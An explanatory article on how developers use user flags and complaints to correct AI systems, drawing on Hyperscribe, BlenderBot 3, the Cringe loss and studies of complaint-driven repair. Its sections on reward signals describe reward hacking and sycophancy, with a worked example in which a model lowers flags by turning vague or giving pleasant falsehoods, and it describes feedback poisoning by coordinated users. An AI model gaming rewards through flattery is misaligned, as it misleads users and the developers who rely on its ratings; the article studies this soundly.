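# Learning from user feedback flags to correct an AI system

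## What a user flag is and how it can change an AI system

A user flag is a mark that a user of an AI product puts on an answer to report that it is bad. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, users usually do this by clicking the thumbs-down button below a reply. These chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The models sometimes give wrong or unhelpful answers that their developers did not foresee. A developer that collects flags can look for what went wrong and change the system. Any such change is a correction, whether the developer edits one sentence or trains a new model.

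Flags are a form of explicit feedback, which is any rating people give on purpose, including thumbs-up and hearts. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a design guide for AI products, describes two ways to use this feedback. A team can read it for recurring themes and change the product by hand, or the product can pass the ratings directly to the model as a signal. Reading feedback takes time and staff. Passing ratings directly to the model makes it possible to use far more of them, but it also passes along any errors they contain.

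### How flags differ from other feedback

A thumbs-down alone gives very little information. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, design guidance from Amazon Web Services, therefore recommends opening a dialogue box after the click, with reasons to tick and an optional text field. Even then, the user decides which answers to judge and by what standard.

Unlike users who flag answers, paid annotators judge answers the developer picks and follow instructions the developer writes. Canvas Medical, which makes software for patient records, has used both kinds of feedback for Hyperscribe, a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts entries for the patient's chart. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) report in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* that twenty recruited clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides for 823 cases, at a median of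 18 minutes a case. Clinicians using Hyperscribe with their own patients left 107 comments in about three months. With the scoring guides, the company could compare versions of the program on the same cases, which it could not do with scattered comments. But only someone using the program at work could complain that a paused recording would not stop until the user resumed it.

Implicit feedback is a judgement that the AI's developer infers from what a user does or says next. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a scheme from earlier research with four forms of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out that the answer was wrong, explains how to correct it, or asks for something that was missing. Such signals are much more common than button presses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers using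 a coding assistant inside Google. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 0.6% of conversation turns, while software that scored the tone of their next message found a signal in about 8%. The software often misclassified pasted error messages as anger. After the researchers corrected for this, it agreed with human readers on 75% of a sample.

A bug report is a claim about the software. A good one describes what the user did and what happened, so that an engineer can reproduce the fault. In practice, bug reports and flags overlap, because a software fault can look to the user like a bad answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such a case from August and September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs made the company's Claude models worse for some users. A few people who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic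 invites both kinds of report, through a thumbs-down button in its chat apps and a bug command in its programming tool, Claude Code. Either can help an engineer in a way that a complaint on social media cannot, because the company's privacy controls limit staff access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback.

### From one thumbs-down to a released correction

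One clinician gave a Hyperscribe note a thumbs-down because the patient had described her father's psychiatric problems and the note recorded them as hers. The clinician found the note nearly perfect otherwise. Hyperscribe's users type comments, so this flag came with a reason.

The product must first store the flag with the conversation and the versions of the model and software that produced the answer, or nobody will be able to reproduce the problem. The next step is to group similar complaints and set aside those that nobody can act on. In Shah and colleagues' analysis, 8 of the 107 comments concerned words credited to the wrong speaker, and 42 concerned missing or inadequate chart entries.

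Diagnosis is the search for the root cause, the earliest fault that produced the bad answer. Hyperscribe turns audio into a transcript, then into instructions, then structured fields, and finally chart entries, and it can log every step. The team traced the mistake about the father to the second step, where the prompt (the standing text that tells the model what to do) was vague about who was speaking.

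Many complaints are not caused by such a fault. The Hyperscribe team allowed for six outcomes: a deployed fix, a question to the clinician, an explanation of how the program works, a feature request, a longer investigation, or a custom setting. Their published tally lists six fixes and seven explanations.

The proposed correction for the speaker problem was a prompt that distinguished between patient, clinician and family members. The team also switched to a speech-to-text service that was better at recognising speakers. A person or a model then reviews the proposal and accepts or rejects it. At Canvas Medical, a new version must draft notes for all 823 cases before release, and the company compares its scores with those of earlier versions. A fix for one complaint can easily break something that nobody had complained about.

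The last stage is to check that the fault has gone. After the changes, complaints about misattributed speech dropped to two. The share of all comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September 2025 to 30% in December. These results are encouraging, but the comments are few and come from early adopters, and newer underlying models may explain some of the improvement. The median benchmark score stayed near 84% through the first four versions, which changed prompts and data formats, then rose to about 95% with the fifth, which introduced the newer models.

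A more direct check is to ask the new system the flagged question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The test measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. Some of the difference in repeated errors may come from how the conversations were selected. If they include ones in which GPT-5.5 made the flagged error, a different model would do better on them even if it were no more accurate overall. OpenAI adds that the conversations are especially error-prone and do not represent ordinary use.

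### Four kinds of correction

Corrections differ in how quickly they take effect, how easily a developer can undo them, and how many people they reach. The times below are rough.

| Correction | Time needed | How to undo it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a text, prompt or knowledge source | Minutes to days | Delete the edit | One user, one topic or everybody, depending on where the text sits |
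| Add training examples | Usually days to weeks | Restore the older model or train again | Everybody who uses the model, mostly on similar questions |
| Change the reward signal | Usually days to weeks | Restore the older model or train again | Everybody, potentially on any subject |
| Roll back to an older version | Hours to about a day | Release the newer version again | Everybody on the newer version, including those it suited |

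Edits don't change the model. At Intel, Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback*, built a system that makes edits automatically. A language model rewrites each user comment as a statement that makes sense by itself. For example, it turns "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" into a sentence about who is president of the United States in 2025. The system stores facts and searches them when a similar question comes in, and it adds remarks about style to the prompt as instructions. Another step merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and drops useless comments. On 30 test questions about recent events, the average score rose from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. No step checks a user's claim against an outside source, so a confident user who is wrong can add a false fact.

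A small edit can also affect many people. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited the length of replies. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained of declining quality, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic had removed the line by April 20.

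New training examples change the model itself. Liu and colleagues give a stronger model the original question, the poor answer and the user's complaint, and have it write a better answer for a second model to imitate. Training on that answer adjusts the second model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Engineers can't later find the example in the weights and delete it, so the practical way to undo the change is to restore an older copy of the model.

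A rollback can work without a diagnosis. In September 2025, Anthropic reversed a change to its Sonnet 4 model as a precaution, although engineers had been unable to reproduce the suspected bug there. However, a rollback also removes useful improvements in the newer version, and it can take time to complete. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, the full rollback took about 24 hours.

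### Reward signals, reward hacking and sycophancy

A reward signal is a number that measures how good a model's answer was during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning uses these signals. The developer gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, and rates them with the reward signals. The developer then updates the model's weights to make the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely, and repeats the cycle over many prompts.

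Suppose the prompt asks whether a business plan is sound, and one answer scores 0.9 and another 0.3. The update favours whatever distinguishes the better-scoring answer. That could be accuracy, but it could also be length or warmth, and a single number does not separate them. Developers usually combine several signals, for instance

total reward = a × correctness + b × safety + c × user approval,

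where a, b and c set how much each one counts. Raising c gives user approval more influence relative to the rest, even if a and b stay the same.

Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating an answer would get. A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for example, might estimate the chance of a thumbs-up. It can then score millions of new answers that no person has read. However, it also reproduces the raters' habits, and its scores are less reliable for kinds of answers they seldom saw.

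Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward is meant to measure. A model can do this without intending to, because training strengthens whatever scores well. Test scores have a similar weakness. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, longer responses have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. In OpenAI's comparison of eight models, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score, 64.2, with answers averaging 4,222 characters. After OpenAI adjusted for length, its score was the lowest, 50.9.

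Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. It becomes a form of reward hacking when the reward depends on users' approval, because praise for a bad business plan may well get a thumbs-up. OpenAI says thumbs data is often useful, but acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

### A worked example with invented numbers

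In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives 1,000,000 answers in a month. Users flag 2% of the wrong answers and 3% of the correct but unwelcome ones, such as an accurate criticism of someone's essay. They never flag correct answers that are welcome.

| Type of answer | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
| Correct but unwelcome | 50,000 | 3% | 1,500 |
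| Correct and welcome | 850,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 3,500 |

Of the 3,500 flags, 2,000 point at real faults, or 57%. The other 98,000 wrong answers, 98% of all the faults, go unreported.

Suppose the developer now trains the model on flags alone, with a reward of −1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. On average, a wrong answer lowers the reward by 0.02 and an unwelcome truth lowers it by 0.03, so the pressure against unwelcome truths is 50% stronger than the pressure against errors. If the system stops giving unwelcome true answers and turns vague instead, flags fall from 3,500 to 2,000, a drop of 43%, but no fault has been corrected. If it replaces those truths with pleasant falsehoods, the result is worse, because wrong answers rise to 150,000. Even if users flag the new falsehoods at the usual 2%, the total is 3,000 flags, still 14% fewer than the original 3,500.

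Three separate problems can make flags misleading, and they need different remedies.

Noise is random error, and flag counts contain it because luck partly determines which wrong answers get flagged. The monthly total would therefore vary by about 60 in either direction even if the system didn't change. A new bug that spoiled 2,000 previously good answers would add only about 40 flags and could pass unnoticed. More data makes such a bug easier to detect. With a hundred times as many answers, it would add 4,000 flags against a random variation of about 600. Real users flag less regularly than this example assumes, and in both the 2025 and 2026 episodes Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation.

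Bias is systematic error, and more data does not reduce it. Even with a hundred million answers, 43% of the flags would still be on correct answers that users did not want to hear. Nam and colleagues describe the same problem among programmers, who may be frustrated by a correct response they do not understand or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. One remedy is to have competent people check a random sample of answers. In the invented system, a sample of 1,000 would include about 100 wrong answers, and users would have flagged two of them.

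Strategic feedback is feedback that users get wrong on purpose. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for complying with harmful requests, to encourage more of it. Google PAIR warns that people who think their feedback benefits only the developer may deliberately give bad feedback. Giving false feedback to change how the system behaves for other people is called feedback poisoning. Suppose 1,000 of the million answers concern one disputed subject, all 1,000 are correct, and honest users flag ten of them. Fifty people who each agreed to flag one more would outnumber the honest flaggers on that subject by five to one. Their flags would add 1.4% to the month's total, which is less than its ordinary random variation. If the developer collected more honest flags to dilute theirs, the group could open more accounts.

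## BlenderBot 3: a public chatbot that asked users why they disliked an answer

In the invented example above, the share of flags that pointed at real faults was an assumption. Meta measured that share for a real chatbot, BlenderBot 3, and published the data. Meta released the chatbot to adults in the United States in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. It was a weak model by current standards, so its error rates are out of date, but the way Meta checked its users' flags is still useful.

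Meta built BlenderBot 3 on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, and trained it further on conversations collected from paid workers. It could search the internet and remember earlier chats. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the launch announcement, explains that researchers could not simulate every kind of conversation and wanted to learn from the public. Within days of the launch, some of the bot's offensive replies caused a controversy. Meta had expected such replies, and in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022), it gave the risk of rude or offensive comments as its reason for collecting feedback.

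### What users could click

Every message from the bot had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon. Clicking the thumbs-down opened a menu where the user could mark the message as off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or bad for some other reason. The user could then type a comment, and the bot responded to the criticism and tried to continue the conversation. A checkbox let users keep a conversation out of the research data.

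Meta released over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, including likes and flags. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed the 227,637 conversations from before mid-November 2022. In these, 31% of users rated at least one message, which is a high share, but most of them rated very few. Users liked about 2% of the bot's messages and flagged another 2%.

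One reason is that rating a message interrupts the chat. For *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 people use the same interface and then interviewed them. One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," and did not want to evaluate messages until afterwards. If absorbed users rate less, the flags come disproportionately from people who were already bored or annoyed, but the study was too small to establish this.

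Ratings are still rare in newer products. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where an AI comments on research papers. Users voted on 690 of 27,587 comments, or 2.5%, and 283 of the votes were dislikes. The site had no menu of reasons for a dislike, so the researchers had a language model guess the reason for each one.

### How often the flags were right

Xu and colleagues paid online workers (crowdworkers) to judge a sample of the bot's messages as good or bad. Three workers judged each message, and the majority decided. The sample included every message that users had flagged as inappropriate and between 1,390 and 6,207 messages of each of the other types.

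| User's rating | Messages in the data | Crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 51,338 | 90% |
| Not rated | 2,637,942 | 82% |
| Flagged: other | 5,195 | 71% |
| Flagged: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53% |
| Flagged: inappropriate | 2,272 | 46% |
| Flagged: off-topic | 21,584 | 38% |

If the sample is representative, crowdworkers would have called about 27,000 of the 55,798 flagged messages (49%) good, so training against every flagged message would discourage nearly as many good replies as bad ones. Treating every unflagged message as good would cause even more errors. About 17.5% of the unrated messages, or some 460,000, were bad by the crowdworkers' standard, and users had flagged only about 6% of all the bad messages.

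A flagged message was still about three times as likely to be bad as an unrated one. A reviewer would find about 175 bad messages in 1,000 unrated ones, and about 616 in 1,000 flagged as off-topic.

The menu of reasons makes the flags more useful because it separates strong evidence from weak. An off-topic flag is worth acting on more often than not. A flag marked "other" is much weaker evidence, since 71% of those messages were good, compared with 82% of unrated messages. The menu also helps identify small groups of messages that deserve a full reading. There were only 2,272 flags for inappropriate messages, few enough for Meta to have crowdworkers check them all.

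Flag rates are not error rates, although Meta came close to treating them that way in its early statements. In August 2022, Meta AI reported that users had flagged 0.16% of replies as rude or inappropriate, and wrote of narrowing the gap to "an ideal 0.0 percent". In the later and larger data, users flagged 0.1% of messages as inappropriate, while crowdworkers put the true share at 1.1%. Users flagged 1.0% of messages as nonsensical, while crowdworkers put the true share at 6.0%.

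The crowdworkers could also be wrong, because they were reading other people's conversations and could not always know what the user had wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. The complaint is sincere, but the recipe may suit the next person who asks. In the paper's data from other chatbots, a language model judged that only 47.9% of complaints should apply to everyone asking the same question. Some of BlenderBot's "wrong" flags may have been personal complaints of this kind. A developer could use them to adapt the model to one person, but should not train them into a model for everyone.

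### Standard and adversarial conversations

Many people came to the demo to provoke the bot. To see whether these users distorted the results, Xu and colleagues divided the conversations using the demo's safety classifier, which labels messages as safe or unsafe. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had labeled more than 5% of its messages unsafe, and standard otherwise. About 60,000 conversations were adversarial and 168,000 were standard.

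Crowdworkers judged 75% of users' messages good in standard conversations, but only 45% in adversarial ones. The share of the bot's messages judged good fell less, from 85% to 77%, and the share judged inappropriate rose from 0.6% to 2.4%.

The accuracy of the flags differed surprisingly little between standard and adversarial conversations. Crowdworkers judged 39% of the messages flagged as off-topic to be good in standard conversations and 36% in adversarial ones. For messages flagged as inappropriate, the figures were 44% and 50%. Likes were less reliable in adversarial conversations, where crowdworkers judged 81% of liked messages good, compared with 92% in standard ones. People who insult a chatbot can evidently still give honest feedback about its replies, so a developer who discarded all ratings from adversarial conversations would lose many useful ones.

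Xu and colleagues call the 5% threshold "relatively arbitrary". Lowering it to 1% raises the number of adversarial conversations from 60,000 to 107,000, almost half the total. The classifier was also unreliable on the demo's data, where it scored 51 out of 100 at finding unsafe messages, compared with 80 to 94 on four public test sets. The gap is partly because the unsafe bot messages in the demo's data were ones the classifier had already failed to stop.

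The proportion of hostile users also depended on circumstances outside the model. Before the launch, Meta advertised a small trial that the press did not cover, and adversarial conversations were much rarer in it. After the launch, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive.

### From ratings to a new reward model

Meta next trained a fairly small reward model, with 400 million weights, on 94,428 good or bad ratings from users and 22,928 from crowdworkers. To filter out careless and dishonest raters, the researchers first removed users whose ratings disagreed too often with a model's predictions. They tested the reward model on messages that all three crowdworkers had rated the same way.

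A reward model trained only on the user ratings was right 80.7% of the time, or 82.0% after the filtering. One trained on crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and one trained on both reached 89.2%. In a separate comparison, a model trained on 1,931 crowdworker labels did slightly better than one trained on about 80,000 user ratings. Adding user ratings helped when there were few crowdworker labels, but made almost no difference once there were nearly 20,000 of those labels.

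This comparison somewhat favours the paid labels because the test measures agreement with crowdworkers. A test based on what users wanted might have narrowed the gap. But for a developer with a modest budget, the result strongly supports paying people to check some answers before collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The version that Meta used for most of its training experiments also learned from existing safety datasets. The researchers used it to label the bot's messages from the demo, which raised the share of messages with a label from about one in 25 to nearly all. The new labels could also correct mistaken flags if the flagged message resembled others that people had liked.

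### The Cringe loss

A language model can learn from good messages by imitating them, but bad messages are harder to train on because a flag does not supply a better reply. Meta used a method from *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022). A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce, and CRINGE stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration".

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and higher scores make a token more likely. For each token in a bad reply, the method picks an alternative at random from the model's own highest-scoring candidates, favouring the likelier ones and leaving out the bad token itself. The loss for that token is

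loss = log(1 + exp(score of bad token − score of alternative)).

Suppose a user asks what to cook and the bot suggests "gravel". If "gravel" has a score of 4 and the alternative "pasta" has a score of 3, the penalty is about 1.31. Training lowers the score for "gravel" and raises the score for "pasta". When the scores reach 2 and 4, the penalty is about 0.13 and has little further effect on them. The total loss is the ordinary loss for imitating good replies plus this penalty multiplied by a chosen weight.

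An earlier method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of the bad token without choosing a particular replacement. Adolphs and colleagues compared it with the Cringe loss by giving models toxic messages to answer. A safety classifier rated 59% of the original model's replies as safe, 87% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after one round with the Cringe loss. The researchers then had the model write new replies, labelled them with the classifier, and trained the model again with these added, which raised the figure to 99.9%. That last figure is biased in the method's favour because the same classifier labelled the new training examples and scored the test, though the method also did better on a separate toxicity test.

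The method has three limitations for learning from user flags. It takes its alternatives from the model, so it works only if the model already has reasonable candidates. It penalises every token in a bad reply, including the harmless ones. Adolphs and colleagues also assumed that the labels were honest.

*Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) later extended the Cringe loss to comparisons between two answers. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes two newer methods, KTO and BCO, that train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels for single answers and don't need such pairs.

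### How much of the improvement came from users

Before retraining the full model, Xu and colleagues tried different combinations of data on a version with 3 billion weights. They measured the share of its replies that the reward model scored as good, and how much their wording overlapped with replies written by experts.

| What the researchers added | Scored good by the reward model | Overlap with expert replies |
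|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All the bot's messages from the demo, good and bad | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| User ratings, used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on user ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on user ratings, paid labels and safety data | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Using the ratings directly achieved little and made the replies less like the experts'. The same ratings worked much better when a reward model first learned from them and then labelled everything else. User ratings alone produced almost nine tenths of the first-round improvement in the reward model's score, but only about a quarter of the improvement in overlap with expert replies. Paid labels and safety data added the rest. Overlap is the more independent measure, because the reward model in the first column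 had also labelled training data for the last two rows.

To build the full model, BlenderBot 3x, Meta started again from OPT-175B and ran three rounds of training with the Cringe loss. Crowdworkers judged replies from BlenderBot 3 and BlenderBot 3x in 213 conversations that Meta had not used to train the reward model and that did not involve unsafe topics. They rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 88.7% of BlenderBot 3x's after the first round of training, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third.

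Meta also released BlenderBot 3x to the public. In 957 conversations, users liked 3.47% of its messages and flagged 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the old model. The increase in likes is encouraging, but the drop in flags probably amounts to one or two dozen clicks, too few to mean much. Flags for off-topic messages fell by more than half, while those for nonsensical and repetitive ones rose slightly.

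BlenderBot 3x was therefore probably better than its predecessor, but the improvement cannot all be attributed to user flags. Meta did not train a full-size model on user ratings alone. The reward model had also learned from paid labels and safety datasets. Before the second round, the researchers added rules to detect repeated phrases and missing punctuation, which the reward model had overlooked. Crowdworkers supplied the training labels and also did the final evaluation, so some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to their preferences.

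### What a thumbs-down leaves out

In the small-model experiments, training on good and bad labels did not make the model safer, which the overall scores would have hidden. In the most hostile conversations, 64% of the original model's replies were safe, compared with 60% after training. The researchers then used the Cringe loss to train the model against known unsafe replies. This barely improved safety, and the model often became incoherent, probably because it had learned what to avoid without learning what to say instead.

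Supplying the missing replies worked. The researchers wrote templates for changing the subject politely, filled in the topic of the conversation, and trained the model to use them in unsafe situations. The model then changed the subject too often, so they also used the Cringe loss to discourage these replies in ordinary conversations. After both changes, more than 99% of replies were safe even in the most hostile group, and the reward model's score for ordinary replies was still 90.4%.

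Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the released conversations but looked for signs of satisfaction in users' next messages instead of the thumbs. They trained programs to predict these signs, then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and chose the one with the best prediction. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful response of at least five words cut the share of controversial replies from 17% to 8.5%. Choosing replies likely to get any response at all raised the share to 24.5%, perhaps because people are more likely to answer when provoked.

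BlenderBot's users had also explained in their own words what was wrong, but Meta did not train BlenderBot 3x on these comments. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, showed how a developer could use such comments. They trained one model to label unrated replies as satisfactory or not, and another to turn bad replies into good ones. Adding the rewritten replies to the training data improved the chatbot.

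## Do users' complaints help a model repair its answers? Two studies that disagree

BlenderBot 3's users rated about 4% of messages, and the programmers in Nam and colleagues' study of Google's coding assistant rated only 0.6% of turns. Follow-up messages are much more common than ratings. At Google, about 67% of conversations continued after the first request, so the researchers could analyse what the programmer wrote after seeing an answer. But most of these messages were neutral. About 7% of all turns had a negative tone and 1% had a positive one.

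A complaint in words can also explain what to change, which a thumbs-down cannot. Two studies tested whether such complaints help a model write a better answer. In 2025, Liu and colleagues got mixed results and called complaints a noisy signal. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported large benefits and argued that earlier researchers had missed these benefits by relying on other AI models for scoring.

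### How researchers find complaints

Both studies sort feedback into the four forms of complaint introduced earlier, plus praise. The scheme comes from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). One of the paper's authors read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the conversations.

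| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something missing, or doubts the answer | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and explains the correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | 18 |
| Points out an error without explaining it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Thanks or praises the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

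A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so the team had a language model copy out and label each phrase that contained feedback. A script then discarded any phrase that did not appear in the user's messages. On the conversations that the researcher had already read, this method picked out 134 phrases, but only 58 were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases.

Some of these errors are debatable. After a model explained how it worked at a user's request, the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The software treated this as a request for missing information, while the researcher saw a new question. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which learns one person's preferences from follow-up messages, allows for the same ambiguity, since a follow-up may simply move the task along.

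Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt and tested it on 109 conversations in which they had labelled every follow-up. Of the messages the software identified as feedback, 61% were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback in the conversations. Experiments that extract feedback automatically therefore train models partly on messages that were not complaints.

Estimates of how often people complain also depend on what counts as a complaint. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were new attempts at an earlier request with feedback added, and 1% were praise. This is far more feedback than Nam and colleagues found at Google, but they counted only messages with a positive or negative tone, while Jin and colleagues counted any added detail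 or clarification.

### The 2025 study: gains on short questions only

Liu and colleagues took complaints from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people often came to test models, and from WildChat, where users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the ones in the conversations, write two new answers to each question. The informed answer was based on the question, the old answer and the complaint, and the fresh answer on the question alone.

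A reward model compared the two answers in each pair. Given both the question and the complaint, it rated the informed answer higher in 48% of the LMSYS pairs and 44% of the WildChat pairs. Given only the question, it did so in 19% and 9%. This drop is understandable, because an answer that meets a later request can look odd as a reply to the original one. The 48% and 44% are stronger evidence against using complaints, because the informed answers showed no advantage even when the reward model had the complaint to judge them by.

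The researchers next trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are more complex and on average about five times as long. GPT-4 scored the models' answers. The table gives the results for training on 20,000 WildChat conversations.

| Training answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
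|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to questions that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Informed answers to questions that drew complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The informed answers produced the best models on the short questions but the worst of the trained models on the long ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting point. Training on LMSYS conversations gave the same pattern on WildBench, but on MT-Bench only Vicuna benefited from the complaints.

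Liu and colleagues suggest that users who write long questions already state what they want, and that training a model to guess unstated wishes may make it follow stated ones less closely. This is plausible because the method trains the model to answer the original question as if the user had already complained, so one person's later demand can become part of the model's usual answer.

The comparison is also flawed because GPT-4o-mini saw the old, unsatisfactory answer only when it wrote the informed version. Seeing that answer could have made the informed version worse, even if the complaint itself was useful.

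### The 2026 study: planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed this flaw by always showing the repairing model the old answer and varying only whether it saw the complaint. To create cases in which they knew what was wrong, they took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. For example, Gemini cut the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive users, so that the command deleted every user. In other answers it reversed cause and effect, swapped a name or inverted a logical condition. Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint about each error. The researchers checked 64 of the altered answers by hand and found that 92% were clearly wrong.

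For a more realistic test, they used 1,000 complaints from public collections of conversations. Gemini 3 Flash (the large model) and Qwen3-8B (the small one) attempted the repairs. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first checked whether each repair dealt with the complaint. It then separately acted as an AI judge, choosing the better of the informed and unaided repairs without seeing the complaint. The last column of the table covers only the cases in which the informed repair had worked and the unaided one had failed.

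| Errors and repairing model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge chose the informed repair when only it had worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Even a vague complaint helped. When the simulated user wrote only something like "Wrong", which is close to a bare thumbs-down, the small model fixed about 10 percentage points more of the planted errors than it did unaided. The gain rose to 17 points when the user described the problem and to 32 when the user gave the solution. For the large model, the gains from these three kinds of feedback were 3, 6 and 9 points.

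The small model still failed to repair its answers for nearly half of the real complaints. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models often fail to make full use of outside feedback. The cause remains unknown, but overconfidence, unfamiliar material and difficult reasoning did not explain it.

### Did the AI judge miss the better repair?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a model tends to miss the same faults when judging an answer as when repairing it. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of repairs by the small model, one made with the user's complaint and one without, in which only the repair made with the complaint had worked. Gemini chose correctly in 88% of cases where it had been able to fix the error without the complaint, but in 72% of cases where it had needed the complaint. This fits earlier evidence from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot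 Arena* (2023), in which AI judges graded mathematics and reasoning questions badly when they did not know the answers.

The judge's failure to notice the error cannot be the whole explanation, though. A judge that saw no difference between two repairs should choose each about equally often or declare a tie. On real complaints to the large model, the judge chose the unaided repair in 63% of the cases where only the informed repair had worked, so something else made it favor the unaided one.

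Style is a likely reason. Unaided repairs more often changed the tone or layout, while informed ones more often changed the content. When a planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the original at least 96% of the time, so it evidently had more trouble when the correct answer was also less polished. The judge did better in a smaller trial with another repairing model, GPT-OSS-20B, choosing the informed repair in 95% of the cases where only that one had worked.

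The results on real complaints have a more serious weakness. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it addressed the complaint, which favours the model that had read the complaint. If a user wrongly told the model that a correct answer was incorrect, a repair that gave in would count as a success, even though a judge would be right to prefer the repair made without the complaint. The researchers acknowledge that addressing a real complaint does not guarantee a better answer, and treat the measure as an approximation.

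Human annotators often disagreed with the automatic verdicts on real complaints. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The list of cases in which "only the informed repair had worked" is therefore unreliable for real complaints, and so are the 34% and 54% that depend on it. The researchers also found that people could not reliably compare the long repairs, so there are no human verdicts to check the judge's against.

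The planted errors are better evidence. They show that an accurate complaint helps a model fix a fault, and that an AI judge can miss the improvement. But they do not overturn the 2025 results, because Liu and colleagues' reward model scored the answers informed by the complaint no higher, even when its input included the complaint.

### Personal wishes and general faults

The studies may also disagree partly because they selected complaints differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only the 47.9% of real complaints that a language model had judged relevant to everyone, leaving out personal wishes like the vegan recipe. A human annotator checked 165 of the model's decisions and agreed with 86%. Liu and colleagues did not filter complaints this way, so many of their informed answers may have suited one user but been poor training examples for a model that serves everyone.

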